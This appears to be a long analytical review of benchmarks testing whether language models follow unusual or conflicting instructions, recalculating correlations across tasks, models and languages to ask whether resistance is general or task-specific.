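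The gap at 2B is too large to be due to chance on a few items. On ASDiv, the 2B model solved 55% of 1,218 problems under the standard instruction. When told to give twice the answer, it gave the original answer on 15% of them. A model that ignored the instruction would have stayed near 55%. When told to choose a wrong answer to reading questions, the same model still chose the right one 80.6% of the time, compared with 81.1% under the standard instruction. Whatever makes the 2B model resist so much on reading questions has much less effect on word problems.

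This is the study's best evidence that resistance depends on the task. The arithmetic condition differs from the others in several ways, so the result can't show which difference mattered.

### Why the three rates are not on one scale

A model answering at random would get an IFFR of 25% on multiple choice, 50% on sentiment and almost zero on arithmetic. The 9B model's 42% on sentiment is therefore close to chance, but to get 42% on arithmetic, it would have had to reproduce a specific number hundreds of times, deliberately or out of habit.

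The 4B model's rates are 49% on multiple choice, 33% on sentiment and 25% on arithmetic, so it seems to resist least on arithmetic. Relative to chance, however, arithmetic ranks highest at 25 points above, followed by multiple choice at 24 points above and sentiment at 17 points below. Subtracting chance doesn't put the tasks on a common scale either, since a fully compliant model would score 0% on all three and so fall furthest below chance on sentiment.

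A high IFFR is also harder to reach on arithmetic. A model that completely ignores the non-standard instruction will repeat its label on nearly every sentiment text, because the task is easy and there are only two labels. On arithmetic, it has to solve the problem correctly a second time under a different prompt, which the 0.8B model could not do reliably. On MultiArith, it gave the right answer to 9% of the problems when asked for the right answer, and to 15% when asked for twice the answer. It solved many problems under only one of the two prompts. Its IFFR of 61% may therefore be about as high as such an inconsistent model can get, and it could be ignoring the doubling instruction almost entirely.

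That explanation doesn't justify the claim about the 2B model, because that model's accuracy against the original answers fell sharply. But even its low accuracy doesn't prove that it complied, because the study doesn't report how often the models printed double.

The MultiArith rates for small models rest on very few items. The 0.8B model answered 8.7% of the 180 problems correctly, which leaves about 16 for the calculation. The 2B model answered 5.9% correctly, which leaves 10 or 11 under each wording. Its mean and standard deviation correspond to 3 repeats out of 11 under two of the wordings and 1 out of 10 under the third, so its rate of 21.5% reflects only seven repeats. The unexpected rise from 5% at 9B to 18% at 27B has a firmer basis, because the 27B model solved about 175 of the problems. The rise is still hard to interpret, since the same model resisted on only 1% of the very similar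 problems in ASDiv.

Even with perfect scoring, the design couldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the kind of reversal, because each task has only one non-standard instruction. On multiple choice and sentiment, the model has to avoid the correct answer, while on arithmetic it has to find the correct answer and double it. The low arithmetic rate could therefore come from either the task or the doubling. Many maths problems end with a step like doubling, but a request for the wrong answer is unusual in any task. If Farajidizaji and Raina had asked for a wrong answer to each sum, the 2B model might have resisted as much as it did on reading questions.

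The answer format also changes with the task, from a letter to a word to a number, and format alone can change which model looks better. Lim and Lim found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.6% on their general-knowledge questions when the options had ordinary numbers, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at 72.3%. When the options had letters, the Llama model dropped to 47.5% and the OLMo model barely changed, at 71.1%. Some of that drop may reflect Lim and Lim's strict scoring of badly formatted answers. Farajidizaji and Raina avoided that problem on multiple choice and sentiment, but had to score arithmetic differently.

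The comparison within multiple choice has the fewest of these faults. At 4B, the model repeated 81% of its correct answers on RACE-Middle, 36% on ARC-Challenge and 31% on OpenBookQA. The three sets have the same chance floor, decoding and kind of reversal, and their wordings differ mainly in that the RACE-Middle ones mention a passage. The gap between RACE-Middle and OpenBookQA is still 50 points, three times the gap between the model's multiple-choice and sentiment averages. The passage may matter because it separates the instruction from the question by several hundred words, or reading questions may have more obvious answers. Either way, multiple choice is too broad a category to have a single resistance rate, at least for this model.

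Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge several of these limits. They note that they tested one model family and three kinds of task, with one type of non-standard instruction for each, and that their measures show when a model fails but not why. They list sensitivity to wording, learned habits and the decoding method as possible reasons. They don't discuss chance floors or the small number of usable arithmetic items.

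### The same instructions on different questions

Giving the same instructions with several sets of questions can separate the effect of the kind of instruction from that of the kind of question. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this in the first version of the benchmark that became KCIF, described in *Evaluating the Instruction-following Abilities of Language Models using Knowledge Tasks*. They combined 13 instructions with five sets of questions: MMLU-Pro (14 academic subjects), MathQA (mathematics), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical tasks) and Winogrande (sentences with a blank to fill).

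The instructions fall into five categories. Three involve changing the correct answer, either by manipulating its text (such as reversing it), changing its format (such as writing a number in words), or adding 1 if it is a number. The other two involve the list of options, either the incorrect ones only or all of them, as in an instruction to join the last letters of every option into a string. Two computer scientists followed 75 of these instructions by hand and got 98.7% and 94.7% right, so the instructions are clear enough for people to follow.

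The same instruction was harder with some questions than with others. Models lost relatively more accuracy on the numerical instruction with MathQA than with MMLU-Pro, and had particular trouble manipulating text from PIQA. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this trouble with PIQA comes from the length of its answers. That would make it a matter of skill, because a model has far more chances to make a mistake when reversing a whole sentence letter by letter than when reversing one word.

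The later version of the benchmark covers 19 models from 2024, whose disclosed sizes range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Unlike the Qwen3.5 models in the three-task experiment, these models received a prompt to reason step by step before answering. Murthy and colleagues first measured how often each model named the letter of the correct option, and then how much accuracy it lost when it had to produce a modified answer. GPT-4o named the correct letter 81% of the time and lost 29 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 36% and lost 33 points, nine tenths of its initial accuracy.

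Comparisons between models of similar size and ability are the useful ones for testing whether models keep the same order across tasks. The table gives two such pairs, with losses in percentage points.

| Model | Correct letter (%) | Text | Number | Format | Incorrect options | All options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81 | 50 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79 | 42 | 39 | 41 | 41 | 43 |
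| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 60 | 21 | 57 | 30 | 29 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 72 | 53 | 50 | 46 | 37 | 40 |

In both pairs, the Qwen model lost more than the other model on text and much less on numbers. A hospital that chose between the two large models by their results on the text instructions would pick Llama, which was worse in every other category. Murthy and colleagues saw a similar contrast across the Qwen and Llama families, with Qwen almost always ahead on numbers and Llama slightly ahead on text. This is a model-by-task interaction, and size can't explain it.

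The benchmark also has full results by category for 15 open models, enough for a rough version of the calculation that five Qwen models could not support. (The two GPT models and the largest Llama took a shorter version of the test, and the largest Llama's average loss doesn't match its losses by category.) The models' scores correlate positively between every pair of categories, with a mean correlation of 0.84 across the ten pairs. So across a wide range of sizes, models keep roughly the same order from one category to another.

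Most of that agreement disappears once we control for model size. The mean correlation is 0.16 with log size held constant, and 0.18 when we also control for accuracy on plain letters. Controlling for accuracy alone leaves 0.47, because size is the better predictor in these data of how well a model handles modified answers. About half of what remains after both controls comes from one pair, the two categories that involve lists of options, which still correlate at 0.90. The other nine correlations average about 0.1. This is closest to the pattern expected from clusters of related tasks, but with 15 models a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, and several of the models are closely related.

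But these scores measure successful compliance, and a model can fail to comply without resisting. Some models added 0.1 to the answer instead of 1. Others, told to append a string to the answer, printed only the string. The two list categories may correlate so highly only because both require sorting options or picking out their last letters. The scoring rules can also affect how models rank. GPT-4o-mini ranked above Llama-3.1-70B in the first version of the benchmark, which scored answers strictly, but below it in the later version, which no longer penalised models for leaving out a required keyword.

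Some of the benchmark's instructions have no effect on some of the questions, such as an instruction to add 1 to any numerical answer when the answer is a word. The model should then give the ordinary correct answer, which is the task default. The models that failed most often to change an answer also did worst when the answer had to stay the same. Mistral-7B scored 5% on the instructions that changed the answer and 25% on those that didn't, compared with 45% and 62% for Qwen2.5-72B, and the other models follow much the same order on both. If a strong pull towards the default caused most of the failures to change an answer, the models with the most failures should have done best when the default was correct. The result is therefore evidence against resistance as the main reason for low scores on this benchmark. It is not evidence against the existence of a disposition, because differences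 in general ability would produce the same result even if some models also had a stronger pull towards the default.

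## Benchmarks with many kinds of unusual instruction

KCIF's instructions all apply to an exam question's answer or its list of options. *Inverse IFEval*, released in September 2025 and later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, covers more varied requests, including deliberate typos and code without comments. It scores 22 models on each of eight question types, so it can show whether models that fail on one type also fail on the others.

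### From annotators' habits to eight types

To test for cognitive inertia, the researchers listed the conventions they had noticed in training data, such as correct answers, readable layout and well-commented code, and reversed each one. Experts wrote the first questions of each type, language models generated many more in the same style, and experts reviewed them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. The last column below gives the 22 models' average English score, in per cent.

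| Type | Example | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Question Correction | A sum whose answer is 1,520, with options from 1,516 to 1,519 | 35 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | Write three sentences containing one, two and three typos | 60 |
| Code without Comments | Write a database command with no comments and no surrounding text | 78 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 45 |
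| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right | 60 |
| Instructional Induction | Two people run a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far did each run? | 54 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | Several questions about gemstones, each withdrawn, then one about a triangle | 63 |
| Counterfactual Answering | Name a novel's author according to a passage that gives the wrong one | 70 |

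Cognitive inertia is compatible with either general or task-specific resistance. Training on tidy responses could leave a model with one broad reluctance to depart from what it learned, or with many separate habits, such as a strong one for lists and a weak one for code comments. The scores also add little evidence that training is the cause. The researchers point to the low scores of two "Instruct" versions of Qwen3, which they describe as fine-tuned, but the high-scoring models had post-training too. A comparison with base models would be more informative.

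Other language models scored the responses. The researchers' original judge reached 88% accuracy against scores verified by human experts. They raised this to 98% by choosing a separate judge for each type and rewriting the judges' instructions. They seem to have measured the final accuracy on the same responses they used to choose the judges, so 98% may be slightly too high.

### Do the same models fail on every type?

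*Inverse IFEval* doesn't report correlations between its types, but they can be calculated from its scores. The table gives them for the 22 models in English.

| | Flaws | Code | Format | Incorrect | Induction | Mid-turn | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correction** | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| **Flaws** | | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
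| **Code** | | | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| **Format** | | | | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| **Incorrect** | | | | | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| **Induction** | | | | | | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| **Mid-turn** | | | | | | | 0.77 |

The correlations average 0.60, and 26 of the 28 are above 0.2, so the types are clearly related. But the correlations range from −0.03 to 0.90, and a single tendency that affected every type about equally would make them similar in size. A model's skill at making deliberate typos strongly predicts whether it will answer from a false passage, but its score on Deliberately Incorrect Answers is almost no help in predicting whether it will notice a flawed question or leave comments out of code.

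One weighted average of scores on the eight types accounts for about 67% of the variance in the standardised scores, and a second, uncorrelated average accounts for another 19%. The types therefore share a broad component, but it leaves a substantial part of the variance unexplained. This resembles the mixed case, in which some types are correlated with each other and others aren't.

Differences between types account for 39% of the variation in raw scores, differences between models' overall averages for 35%, and the model-by-task interaction and noise together for the remaining 26%.

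The Chinese questions help separate interaction from noise. On each type, the models' English and Chinese scores correlate between 0.80 and 0.95. The residuals after subtracting each model's average and each type's average correlate at 0.83 between the two languages. Most of that 26% is therefore a stable pattern of which models fail on which types. However, the two versions share content and judges, so a new set of questions might give a somewhat different pattern.

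In the preprint, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0 on Deliberately Incorrect Answers in English and 26 in Chinese. The conference version changes the English score to 28.7, which removes the large gap between languages, although the model's published overall score still matches an English score of 0. The calculations here use 28.7. With 0 instead, Deliberately Incorrect Answers would correlate at 0.07 with Question Correction and 0.01 with Code without Comments, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which score is right.

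The correlations for code might be low because the models' scores fall in a narrow range, from 62% to 86%. The English score is also based on few questions. The paper lists 198 code questions and 82 formatting questions across both languages, but its overall scores add up only if the two counts are swapped, which leaves 41 code questions in English. Still, the models' code scores correlate at 0.80 between languages and at 0.65 with Question Correction, so noise alone can't explain why they have no relation to Deliberately Incorrect Answers.

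Shared judges don't explain the pattern either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored both Intentional Textual Flaws and Counterfactual Answering, which correlate at 0.90, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both types in the pair that correlates at −0.03. Intentional Textual Flaws and Instructional Induction also correlate at 0.90, though different judges scored them.

### Models with opposite strengths

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has the highest English score on Question Correction and one of the lower scores on Deliberately Incorrect Answers. Claude 4 Opus shows nearly the reverse pattern. The table gives percentage scores for these two models and four others.

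| Model | Question Correction, English | Same, Chinese | Incorrect Answers, English | Same, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9 | 59.3 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 29.6 | 39.3 | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 14.8 | 37.8 | 83.2 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 5.9 | 17.0 | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 34.8 | 45.2 | 21.9 | 20.4 |

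The contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Opus appears in both English and Chinese, so it isn't an accident of English wording. Scores can still differ a lot between the two languages. For example, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 36 points higher in Chinese than in English on Deliberately Incorrect Answers. The researchers suggest that it does better in Chinese overall because its developers are Chinese. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Instruct version has the same developers and didn't improve on this type of instruction.

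GPT-OSS-120B's weakness is quite specific to Deliberately Incorrect Answers. It ranks eighth among the 22 models in English overall, but would rank third if the benchmark left out that category. It scored 71.7% on Counter-Conventional Formatting, second only to GPT-5. A model with a strong general tendency to stick to its defaults should have scored lower there, because the lists and paragraphs it had to give up are defaults too.

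The hospital choosing a model to extract information from clinical notes would care most about Counterfactual Answering, because both tasks require the model to report what a text says even when it contradicts what the model has learned. GPT-OSS-120B scored 75.9% on this type and Claude 4 Opus scored 85.2%. Claude is still the better choice, but its lead is 9 points, compared with 58 on Deliberately Incorrect Answers.

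Scores on different types correlate partly because extended reasoning raises most scores on this benchmark. GPT-4.1, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two Qwen3 Instruct models appear to have answered without it. All six scored below 34% on Deliberately Incorrect Answers, while every other model except GPT-OSS-120B scored above 56%. That type therefore mostly separates models by whether they used extended reasoning, and scores on other types will correlate with it if reasoning raises them too.

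Among the sixteen remaining models, Deliberately Incorrect Answers has an average correlation of only 0.18 with the other seven types, while those seven have an average correlation of 0.70 with one another. Deliberately Incorrect Answers is the type closest to the multiple-choice request for a wrong option. Its low average depends heavily on GPT-OSS-120B, and rises to 0.43 without that model.

The average of 0.70 doesn't establish a general disposition either, because it could be due to the models' size or ability. Half of the 22 models are closed, and the benchmark provides neither their sizes nor a measure of how well each model handles the same items under standard instructions, so it's not possible to control for size or ability.

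### Which questions measure resistance?

Question Correction contains no unusual instruction. A model sees an ordinary multiple-choice question with no correct option, and gets credit for pointing this out even though nobody asked it to check. In one example, the model has to find the weight of an empty cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out 75 grams, noticed that this wasn't an option, and chose 45 grams. The model may have a strong habit of always choosing an option, or it may be treating the multiple-choice format as an instruction and obeying it too literally.

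Instructional Induction mostly tests careful reading. The question about the two runners is simple, and their speeds are included as a distraction. A model that calculates with the speeds has followed a familiar solution pattern, but it hasn't disregarded an instruction to do otherwise. Mid-turn Instruction Modification is closer to the usual idea of resistance, but the superseded request comes from the prompt, not training.

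Four types of instruction ask more directly for something unusual: textual flaws, code without comments, unconventional formatting and incorrect answers. The mean correlation among these four is 0.49, slightly lower than the 0.60 for the full set. It should be higher if the doubtful types caused the benchmark's irregular correlations.

Even these four types combine resistance with other failures. When asked for sentences with one, two and three typos, Claude 4 Opus put four typos in the third sentence, which was a counting error rather than resistance to misspelling words. GPT-OSS-120B, told to avoid "bullet point format", wrote a numbered list. The researchers counted this as a failure, which is probably what a user would want, but someone reading the instruction literally could disagree.

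Doubao, a ByteDance model, shows much clearer resistance. It was told that it could answer only one of five simple questions correctly, but it answered all five correctly. A model that got two right would also fail, even though it had changed most of its answers, so this type of instruction tests precise control over the number of errors as well as willingness to make them.

Refusals could also explain some low scores, since a model might object to giving false information. The benchmark doesn't report how often models refused. The published examples of GPT-OSS-120B's errors don't cover Deliberately Incorrect Answers, so we can't tell from them whether it refused, miscounted or answered everything correctly. If refusal were an OpenAI policy, we might expect OpenAI's other models to score low too, but o3-mini scored 93.9%, the highest of all 22 models.

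The researchers also drew several responses to each question and kept the best one. With 32 attempts, four of the five models they tested approached or exceeded 90%, so most single-attempt failures don't show that the model is incapable of the task. We'd expect this result if models have a default they can sometimes depart from, but also if they miscount typos at random, because a model with enough attempts will eventually count correctly.

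*Inverse IFEval* doesn't include scores for each item under a standard instruction, which would help show whether the unusual instruction caused a failure. A model that writes broken code when told to leave out comments might have failed even with comments allowed. *ReFormBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem for formatting. It first lets each model answer the question without any format constraint, then chooses a format that requires a change from that answer. Models have different defaults, so an instruction to avoid lists doesn't test resistance in a model that would have written a paragraph anyway.

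*ReFormBench* also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents (models that program over many steps). Its designers observe what an agent does without a given rule, and separately test whether it obeys rules that oppose its default behavior. Both designs are closer to the paired instructions of the three-task experiment, and either would make a model's failures easier to interpret. All 22 models in the *Inverse IFEval* table date from 2025, so its profiles may not describe newer models from the same developers.

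### Rankings on usual and unusual instructions

*Inverse IFEval* adapts its name from IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as how often a letter must appear. Few of these requirements go against a model's training the way requests for deliberate errors do. If resistance were just poor instruction following, the two benchmarks should rank models similarly.

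The researchers compare the rankings of 13 models, counting Claude 4 Opus twice, once with thinking and once without. The table gives both ranks.

| Model | IFEval | Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 9 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 4 Opus, no thinking | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 4 |
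| Kimi-K2 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 10 | 8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 11 | 7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 12 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 11 |

The rank correlation is about 0.47, so a high rank on IFEval only modestly predicts a high rank on the other benchmark. Qwen3-235B Instruct falls furthest, from fifth to last. The paper's text puts it 15th, but the chart has only 13 places. The researchers conclude that their benchmark reveals an additional dimension of instruction following.

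That conclusion is reasonable, but much of the extra dimension seems to reflect whether a model used thinking. All three models that answered without thinking fell in rank, and among the ten that used it, the rank correlation is about 0.71. More than half of the remaining difference between the rankings comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from fourth to ninth. It fell because of its low score on Deliberately Incorrect Answers, so its drop is better evidence of a specific difficulty than of a general one.

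IFEval also has some faulty questions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that requires the letter "o" at least six times, while the scoring program checks for fewer than six. Such errors affect few prompts, so they could swap the ranks of models with nearly equal scores but are unlikely to move a model by eight places.

### What factor analyses add

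Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations between many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies it to 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance. The figure for Inverse IFEval is similar, at about 67%, though it comes from a slightly different method and far fewer models. The component shared by scores on different unusual instructions may therefore be largely the general ability that ordinary benchmarks already measure.

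Narrower factors can exist alongside a large general one. In Ilić and Gignac's data on 12 ordinary tests, a single factor fitted poorly even though the tests were highly correlated, so they had to add a weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so finding several factors doesn't rule out size as a common cause.

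*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports a separate factor for instruction following. The tests most closely tied to it are TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and SQuALITY, which involves summarising long stories. The factor's name is an interpretation of what those tests share. Neither test requires a model to abandon its usual answer, so the factor can't show whether models that resist one non-standard instruction also resist others.

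Models that follow one kind of ordinary constraint well do seem to follow other kinds well. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on four categories of constraint: content, format, language and length. A typical constraint requires a particular keyword, a table or a maximum number of words. In the published scores, correlations between categories range from 0.61 to 0.83. The correlations in Inverse IFEval vary much more, which suggests that unusual requests differ from one another more than ordinary constraints do. However, the two benchmarks tested mostly different models, and *MulDimIF* often puts several categories into the same prompt, which may raise the correlations between them.

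## Conflicts with conversation history, authority and stored knowledge

Most of the tests so far set an instruction against habits from training. An instruction can also conflict with earlier turns of the conversation, an instruction from someone with more authority, or facts the model has learned. If resistance is a general disposition, the models that resist most in one of these conflicts should also resist most in the others.

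However, a model can fail in these conflicts by silently returning to the task default, copying earlier replies, obeying someone else, or objecting openly. The same model could fail often in one way and rarely in another, so each study helps show whether resistance is task-specific or general only to the extent that its failures resemble a silent return to the default.

### Scripted replies that contradict the instruction

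Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested whether a model keeps following an instruction when its own earlier replies seem to ignore it. For example, a user tells the model to answer every question with "USA", but the experimenters write the model's first replies, all of which are "EU". The model then answers a new factual question, such as the capital of France, on its own. An answer of "USA" follows the instruction, while "EU" follows the pattern in the conversation.

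Five conditions work like this, with a fixed word or sentence as the answer. In eight task-based conditions, the model has to write a full response in a particular way, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies are in French, or solving programming problems in JavaScript when the scripted replies use Python. Conversations contain 1 to 50 scripted replies, with twelve lengths tested and 35 sets of questions for each length.

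The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. The half-point is the smallest number of scripted replies at which the model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed-output (%) | Half-point | Task-based (%) | Half-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
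| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |

Camassa and Shiller report fixed-output figures of both 10% (shown here) and 17% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The 17% comes from a comparison with the reasoning version, which followed far more instructions. They don't explain why the two figures differ, but the gap is too small to affect the conclusions below.

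Models that follow more instructions in one group of conditions also tend to follow more in the other. The two columns of percentages correlate at 0.68, and still do without the two Llama models, whose fixed-output scores are far above the rest. Averaging the scores within each model family gives 0.64, so closely related models don't account for the result. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.9.

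Model size doesn't explain this agreement. Llama 3.3, Llama 3.1 and Hermes-4 all have 70 billion parameters, but they followed 99%, 89% and 2% of the fixed-output instructions and 70%, 57% and 4% of the task-based ones. Ability doesn't explain much of it either. Camassa and Shiller compared their results with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and IFBench, a test of ordinary instruction following. Neither benchmark correlated significantly with the fixed-output scores, while the task-based scores correlated at 0.35 with GPQA and 0.55 with IFBench. Given those figures, holding either benchmark constant would leave a correlation of at least 0.63 between the two groups of conditions.

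A general disposition would produce this pattern. The three-task experiment couldn't show it, because its five models differed mainly in size. But the two groups of conditions share a procedure, so both may measure how much weight a model gives its earlier replies. That weight would matter much less for a single unusual request with no prior conversation.

When a model fails by answering "EU" to a question about the capital of France, it has copied the conversation rather than returned to the task's default answer, "Paris". The published rates don't show how often a model neither followed the instruction nor copied the conversation, for instance by answering the question normally or objecting. Every conversation contains at least one scripted reply, so there is also no baseline for whether Hermes-4 would have followed these instructions without opposition.

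### Where the order changes

Eleven of the 13 models followed task-based instructions more often than fixed-output ones, but the two Llama models followed them less often, by 29 and 32 percentage points. Differences between the models' overall averages account for 74% of the variation in the table's percentages, although they would account for about 48% in a table of random numbers with the same dimensions. The difference between the two groups of conditions accounts for 8%, and the remaining 18% combines the model-by-task interaction and noise.

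Part of that interaction seems to come from the form of the reply. Task-based replies require the model to engage with the question, and they vary between turns. Camassa and Shiller tried to separate these two features in three models. In one new condition, the model classifies each question as "science" or "humanities", so it has to read the question but replies with one word. In another pair of conditions, it ignores the question and writes a few sentences about animals or geography.

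| Condition | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Classify the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Random facts, average of two topics | 41 | 87 | 62 |

The paper concludes that varied output makes models more robust, while engagement with the question matters little. This fits the results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 but not Llama. The paper describes Llama as close to its ceiling on all the new conditions, but it followed only 51% and 73% of the random-facts instructions, and GPT-5.2 did better on both. Someone choosing between these two models would pick Llama for one-word answers and GPT-5.2 for free text.

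Warning the models about the scripted replies also had mixed effects. Five of six models followed the "USA" instruction more often when the user explained that the models hadn't written the earlier replies. Gemma-3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that fall to noise, because they ran only 15 trials per setting. But even in a single set of 15 trials, chance would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time.

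### Uniform and selective models

Some of the fixed sentences agree with a model's training and others don't. In one condition, the user asks for "I love being helpful" and the scripted replies say "I hate being helpful". A second condition swaps the two sentences, and another pair uses "The earth is round" and "The earth is flat". Camassa and Shiller call an instruction aligned if it asks for the true or helpful sentence and misaligned if it asks for the other one.

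Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the aligned instructions and 6% of the misaligned ones, so its average of 49% is not representative of either. Its score on the "USA" instruction, where training presumably favours neither answer, works out at about 60%. Llama 3.3 followed nearly all of both the aligned and misaligned instructions, and its two scores differed by one point. Gemma-3 27B was just as uniform, but it followed almost none of either.

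A model may resist conflicting instructions uniformly, at roughly the same rate whatever they ask for, or selectively, at a rate that depends on whether its training supports the request. An overall resistance score is much more informative for a uniform model. For a selective model, the score mostly reflects how many unsupported requests the experimenter happened to include.

A model that is selective in one condition may not be selective in another. In two of the task-based conditions, the model is told to answer questions such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, while mentioning that it likes, or dislikes, being helpful. Here Opus's gap between aligned and misaligned instructions shrinks from 81 points to 1. Kimi K2 had a 4-point gap on the fixed sentences, but here it followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking. Across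 the 13 models, the two gaps correlate at only 0.19, although this rises to 0.53 without Opus.

The misaligned conditions come closest to testing the influence of training. But in these conditions the scripted replies and the model's training both favour the same sentence, so a low score can't show which influence mattered more.

### Two instructions with different authority

Many applications give a model a system message from the application's developer and a separate message from the user. Model developers generally intend the system message to take priority when the two conflict. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using pairs of constraints that a response can't satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. One constraint went into the system message, and the other went into the user's message with an ordinary task,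 such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. The experimenters then swapped the constraints between the two messages.

The six models, all from 2024, followed 75% to 91% of the constraints when there was no conflict. When constraints conflicted, the models followed only the system message's constraint 10% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time, on average.

To measure what the models prefer when nobody sets a priority, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user's message, in both orders. They then calculated each model's constraint bias:

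$$\text{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}$$

Here $R_{c1}$ is the share of responses that satisfy only the first constraint, and $R_{c2}$ the share that satisfy only the second. If 60% satisfy only the first and 20% only the second, the bias is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means no preference, while 1 or −1 means the model always favours the same constraint. Many of the measured biases were larger than 0.5 in either direction.

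All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, at least ten sentences to fewer than five, and omitting certain keywords to including them. In the earlier sum, a preference shared by every model is part of the task effect. Other preferences differed between models. Qwen strongly favoured responses under 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured responses over 300. A test that used only length limits could therefore make either model look more obedient, depending on which limit the experimenter put in the system message.

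Constraint bias resembles a task default, since it shows what a model does when no priority determines which instruction to follow. The failures in the main experiment are different. If a developer asks for 300 words and a user asks for fewer than 50, a model that writes 40 words has still followed the user's instruction, but it may not treat the system message as more important.

In a further experiment, Geng and colleagues labelled the two constraints and explained in the user's message which one took priority. Llama-3.1-70B then obeyed the priority constraint 80% of the time, up from 14%, and overtook GPT-4o, which rose from 47% to 75%. Most of Llama's original failures therefore probably came from how it handled system messages, and the models' ranking on this test is weak evidence of which ones tend to stick to a default.

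### A passage against stored knowledge

The hospital's clinical notes raise a different problem because they may contradict what the model has learned. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied such conflicts in six models. They asked each model about a fact in several wordings and kept only the facts on which its answers were consistent. Then they gave it a passage that either agreed with its answer or contradicted it. For example, a model might answer that most residents of the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, and then be given a passage in which many work in IT, medicine and engineering.

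The models received the same passages in two tasks, both with four answer options. In the context-only task, they had to answer using the passage alone. In the memory-only task, they had to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models, in per cent, for three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the model's knowledge, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that also explained why the contradicting answer was right.

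| Model | Context-only: agrees | Contradicts | Explains | Memory-only: agrees | Contradicts | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 |

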